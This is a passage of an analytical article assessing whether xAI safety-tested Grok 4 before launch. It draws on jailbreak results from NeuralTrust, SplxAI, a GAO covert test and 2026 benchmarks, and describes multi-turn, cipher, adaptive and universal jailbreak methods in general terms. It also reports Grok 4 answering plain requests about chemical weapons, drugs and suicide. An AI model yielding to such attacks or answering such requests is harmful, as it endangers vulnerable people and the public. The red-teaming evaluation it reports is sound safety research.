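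Two researchers at rival companies publicly criticized xAI. Samuel Marks, who works on safety at Anthropic, called the launch "reckless" and a break with industry practice. He wrote that Google and OpenAI at least do something to assess safety before release, while xAI does not, though he could only see that xAI had published no safety assessment, not whether it had done one. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave at OpenAI, called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible" and said it was unclear whether the company had done any safety training. Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*, quotes Barak as saying that he had hesitated to comment because he works for a competitor.

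Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied that it was "false" to say the company had run no dangerous-capability evaluations, but he gave no results. Such evaluations measure what a model could help somebody do, for example by testing how much it knows about handling viruses, rather than whether it refuses to help. Hendrycks could be right even if xAI had hardly tested its safeguards.

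### Three explanations

NeuralTrust's result has at least three possible explanations. xAI may have done little testing of its safeguards. It may have tested them, found them weak and launched anyway, perhaps because it wanted a less restricted model or didn't want to delay. Or it may have tested them with some care, but mainly with single messages and prewritten jailbreak prompts, and so missed an attack that builds over several messages.

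The evidence that xAI's testing was narrow comes mostly from its later model cards, which relied on single-turn tests for a year after the launch. If the company tested that way in August, it probably had no better method in July. But those cards can't show that xAI ran even single-turn tests before the launch.

More than one of these explanations can be true. A company might test one safeguard carefully and barely test another, or run a narrow test and ignore a bad result.

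### Why the jailbreak alone is weak evidence

NeuralTrust reported jailbreaking GPT-5 just as quickly the following month. *AI Social Engineering*, an article from the United Nations University, describes a separate jailbreak of GPT-5 in the same period by SPLX, another company that sells AI security products.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, later had similar success with four of the most widely used chatbots. Its investigators covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026, reports that in under 12 hours each, all four produced information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack. The investigators triggered safeguards every time and got past them with common techniques. They also checked that the plans were viable, partly by interviewing experts,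 which NeuralTrust doesn't appear to have done. GAO labels the chatbots only as Platforms A to D, so readers can't tell how Grok compared with the others. GAO had already warned in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that no generative AI system at the time was immune to misuse.

If nearly every model can be jailbroken, a jailbreak of one should barely change anyone's mind about how its developer tested it. The size of the change follows from Bayes' rule, in which the new odds of one explanation against another equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the probability of the evidence under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second.

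Suppose, with invented numbers, that thin and thorough testing start out equally likely, and that an early jailbreak is certain after thin testing and 90% likely after thorough testing. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.9, or about 1.11, so an early jailbreak raises the probability of thin testing from 50% to only about 53%.

Suppose instead that the evidence is the model answering plain requests for dangerous instructions, which is 50% likely after thin testing and 5% likely after thorough testing. The likelihood ratio is 10, so starting again from even odds, the probability of thin testing rises to about 91%.

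### Answers to plain requests

Evidence of this second kind appeared in July 2025. On 10 and 11 July, while NeuralTrust was running its own test, the anonymous tester who later noticed xAI's new filters got detailed answers from Grok 4 on subjects including chemical and biological weapons, an illegal drug and suicide. The tester used little more than plain requests, avoiding role play and gradual escalation. Summaries of the model's reasoning often described a request as dangerous or illegal, yet the model then answered it.

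The tester seems to have used the paid app, where xAI's system prompt was in place. If so, an empty system prompt can't explain the answers.

This is still one anonymous person's report, with no count of failed attempts and no expert check of the answers. Al-Sibai quotes the tester's conclusion that Grok 4 had "no meaningful safety guardrails", but that was too strong, since the model had refused NeuralTrust's first, overly direct attempts. Barak made a similar complaint about advice on weapons, drugs and suicide, but he may have been relying on the same report. Better support comes from the critic who got an answer to a plain request about a nerve agent in late August, after xAI had added safeguards.

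If the report is broadly right, narrow testing is a poor explanation, because single-turn tests would have caught a model that answered plain requests. The report can't show whether xAI did little testing or found the weakness and launched anyway, since either would lead to the release of the same model. Suppose all three explanations start out equally likely, and the chance of the model answering plain requests is 50% under little testing, 50% under launching anyway and 5% under narrow testing. The first two explanations then have a probability of about 48% each, and narrow testing about 5%.

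Hendrycks's reply doesn't settle the question either. If xAI had tested Grok 4's knowledge of weapons, it had even more reason to check whether the model would give that information to anyone who asked.

### Tests with and without a system prompt

SPLX, then called SplxAI, published a more systematic test on 14 July. SplxAI's *Grok 4 Without Guardrails* (2025) describes running more than 1,000 attack scenarios on Grok 4 with no system prompt, with a basic one and with one that the firm's own software had strengthened. With no system prompt, Grok 4 scored 0.30 out of 100 for security and 0.42 for safety, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, an older model, scored 33.78 and 18.04 under the same conditions. A well-known jailbreak text that had been online for more than a year worked on Grok 4 in the third test run.

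With a basic system prompt, Grok 4 scored 90.74 for security and 98.81 for safety. The model could therefore refuse when told to, but xAI had apparently not trained it to do so reliably by default. CyberScoop, a trade publication, noted that language models often need such prompting, but that Grok 4 lagged behind some of its biggest competitors without it.

SplxAI sells software that strengthens system prompts, so it stood to benefit from a very low first score. But its product added only about three points for security and one for safety beyond the basic prompt, which any developer could write. SplxAI published no GPT-4o score with a basic prompt, so its results don't show whether Grok 4 was still behind once both models had instructions. The scoring may also exaggerate how badly the models did without a system prompt. Both got 0.00 for "business alignment", perhaps because they had no information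 about the business.

The firm's test of GPT-5 a month later makes xAI look less unusual. According to UNU, GPT-5 failed 89% of the tests with no system prompt and 43% with a basic one. Grok 4 did worse than GPT-5 without a system prompt, but apparently much better with one. The comparison is rough because UNU gives a single failure rate, while SplxAI scored security and safety separately.

A few hours of trying old jailbreak texts through the API would have revealed the problem. Perhaps nobody at xAI did this, or perhaps the company knew about the problem and expected the developers who bought access to write their own safety instructions. Leaving that work to developers would be defensible if xAI had warned them, and such a warning would normally appear in a model card.

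Microsoft, which offers Grok 4 through its Azure cloud service, warned customers about the model. In the model's catalogue entry, last updated in September 2025, Microsoft reports that it found Grok 4 "less aligned" than the other models it had evaluated and offered in the same way. Grok 4 was more likely to produce harmful content and scored lower on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. Microsoft told customers to add safety instructions and a content filter, and to run their own tests. The text of the entry gives no scores, but the finding is credible because Microsoft had a commercial reason to speak well of a model it was selling.

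### Comparisons from 2026

Two large studies from 2026 compare xAI's models with others under the same conditions. Neither tested the model xAI launched in July 2025, so they are better evidence of the company's general approach than of how it handled that launch.

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 121 models on safety, security and privacy. The model it calls "Grok 4" is actually Grok 4 Fast, the September model for which xAI had begun inserting a safety prompt in the API. The researchers last tested it on 7 November, evidently in 2025. They used three kinds of jailbreak: manipulative texts, requests disguised in codes or ciphers, and an adaptive attack in which a second AI model keeps rewriting the jailbreak. The table gives rounded scores for five of the models, where 100 means that every attack failed.

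| Model tested | Manipulative texts | Codes and ciphers | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 68 | 74 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 97 | 100 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 65 | 5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 99 | 97 | 75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 96 |

Grok 4 Fast did very well against fixed attacks and badly against the adaptive one. One would expect this result from a company that tests mainly with fixed texts, and it is the best support for the narrow-testing explanation, at least for the autumn of 2025. However, the imbalance is common. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored about 95 and 96 on the fixed attacks and 20 on the adaptive one.

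Grok 4 Fast also beat GPT-4o on all three, averaging 73.2 to 51.4. GPT-4o was slightly ahead, 78.0 to 76.0, on the study's overall index, which also covers areas such as privacy, bias and made-up facts. Deniz and colleagues' results therefore don't support the idea that xAI's safeguards were always the worst in the industry.

The other study is less flattering. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, give the full results behind FAR.AI's estimate of what it costs to break each model. They looked for universal jailbreaks, defined as those that work on at least 75% of the test requests in a field. The five fields were chemical threats, biological threats, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. The researchers randomly combined known techniques into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer put together 500 more. All 1,500 were fixed rather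 than adaptive.

In July 2026, 63 of the random attacks and 385 of the expert's were universal against Grok 4.5 in at least one field. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the numbers were 18 and 231. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. They found some in Grok 4.3, which they had tested about two weeks before Grok 4.5. Grok 4.5 no longer had any in biology, but it had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four fields.

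Differences in safeguards probably explain these results better than narrow testing, which can't account for them alone. The attacks were fixed, so a company that had tested its model against a wide range of fixed jailbreaks should have found many of these weaknesses. Grok 4.5's API blocked over 80% of plain biology requests before the model could answer, but none of those about explosives or cyberattacks. Gemini had a similar gap, and neither model had any universal jailbreaks in biology. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic deployed in May 2025 and OpenAI in July. Even xAI's best-defended competitors had therefore only just begun to use layered defences when Grok 4 came out.

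Timm and colleagues also sent each request ten times without any jailbreak. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of 180 technical requests at least once, compared with one each for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol and none for Claude Fable 5. It answered none of the 180 requests whose harmful purpose was obvious, which is a clear improvement on what the anonymous tester reported a year earlier. The results also fit xAI's policy of refusing requests that show clear intent, since the technical requests were dangerous in substance but stated no purpose. The model could identify the technical requests as harmful, since it labelled or blocked 359 of all 360 requests as harmful when the researchers asked it to classify them.

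### Do weak refusals matter for catastrophic risk?

Some people who worry about AI catastrophe think that critics of Grok 4's refusals focused on the wrong problem. In a reply to the anonymous tester, one commenter argued that refusing ugly requests is mostly brand safety, and that the danger of a future system taking control from humans depends far more on how capable it is. The commenter was more concerned about xAI's decision to build such a powerful model, and thought that training it to refuse such requests would hardly help. The commenter added that a model trained to be helpful without refusing might be more useful for supervising other AI systems, though it could also be less useful.

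The tester largely agreed about existential risk from current models, but was more worried about people in crisis who could easily get instructions for harming themselves. Others replied that if xAI can't get a model to refuse a request for a nerve agent, or doesn't bother to, that is a bad sign for how it will handle harder safety problems.

The most persuasive reply is that xAI itself, in its August model card, relied on safeguards to keep the risk from biological and chemical weapons low. It could have argued instead that safeguards against misuse hardly matter for today's models, or that Grok 4 lacked the knowledge to be dangerous. If the safeguards didn't work, xAI had failed at a basic safety task it had set itself.
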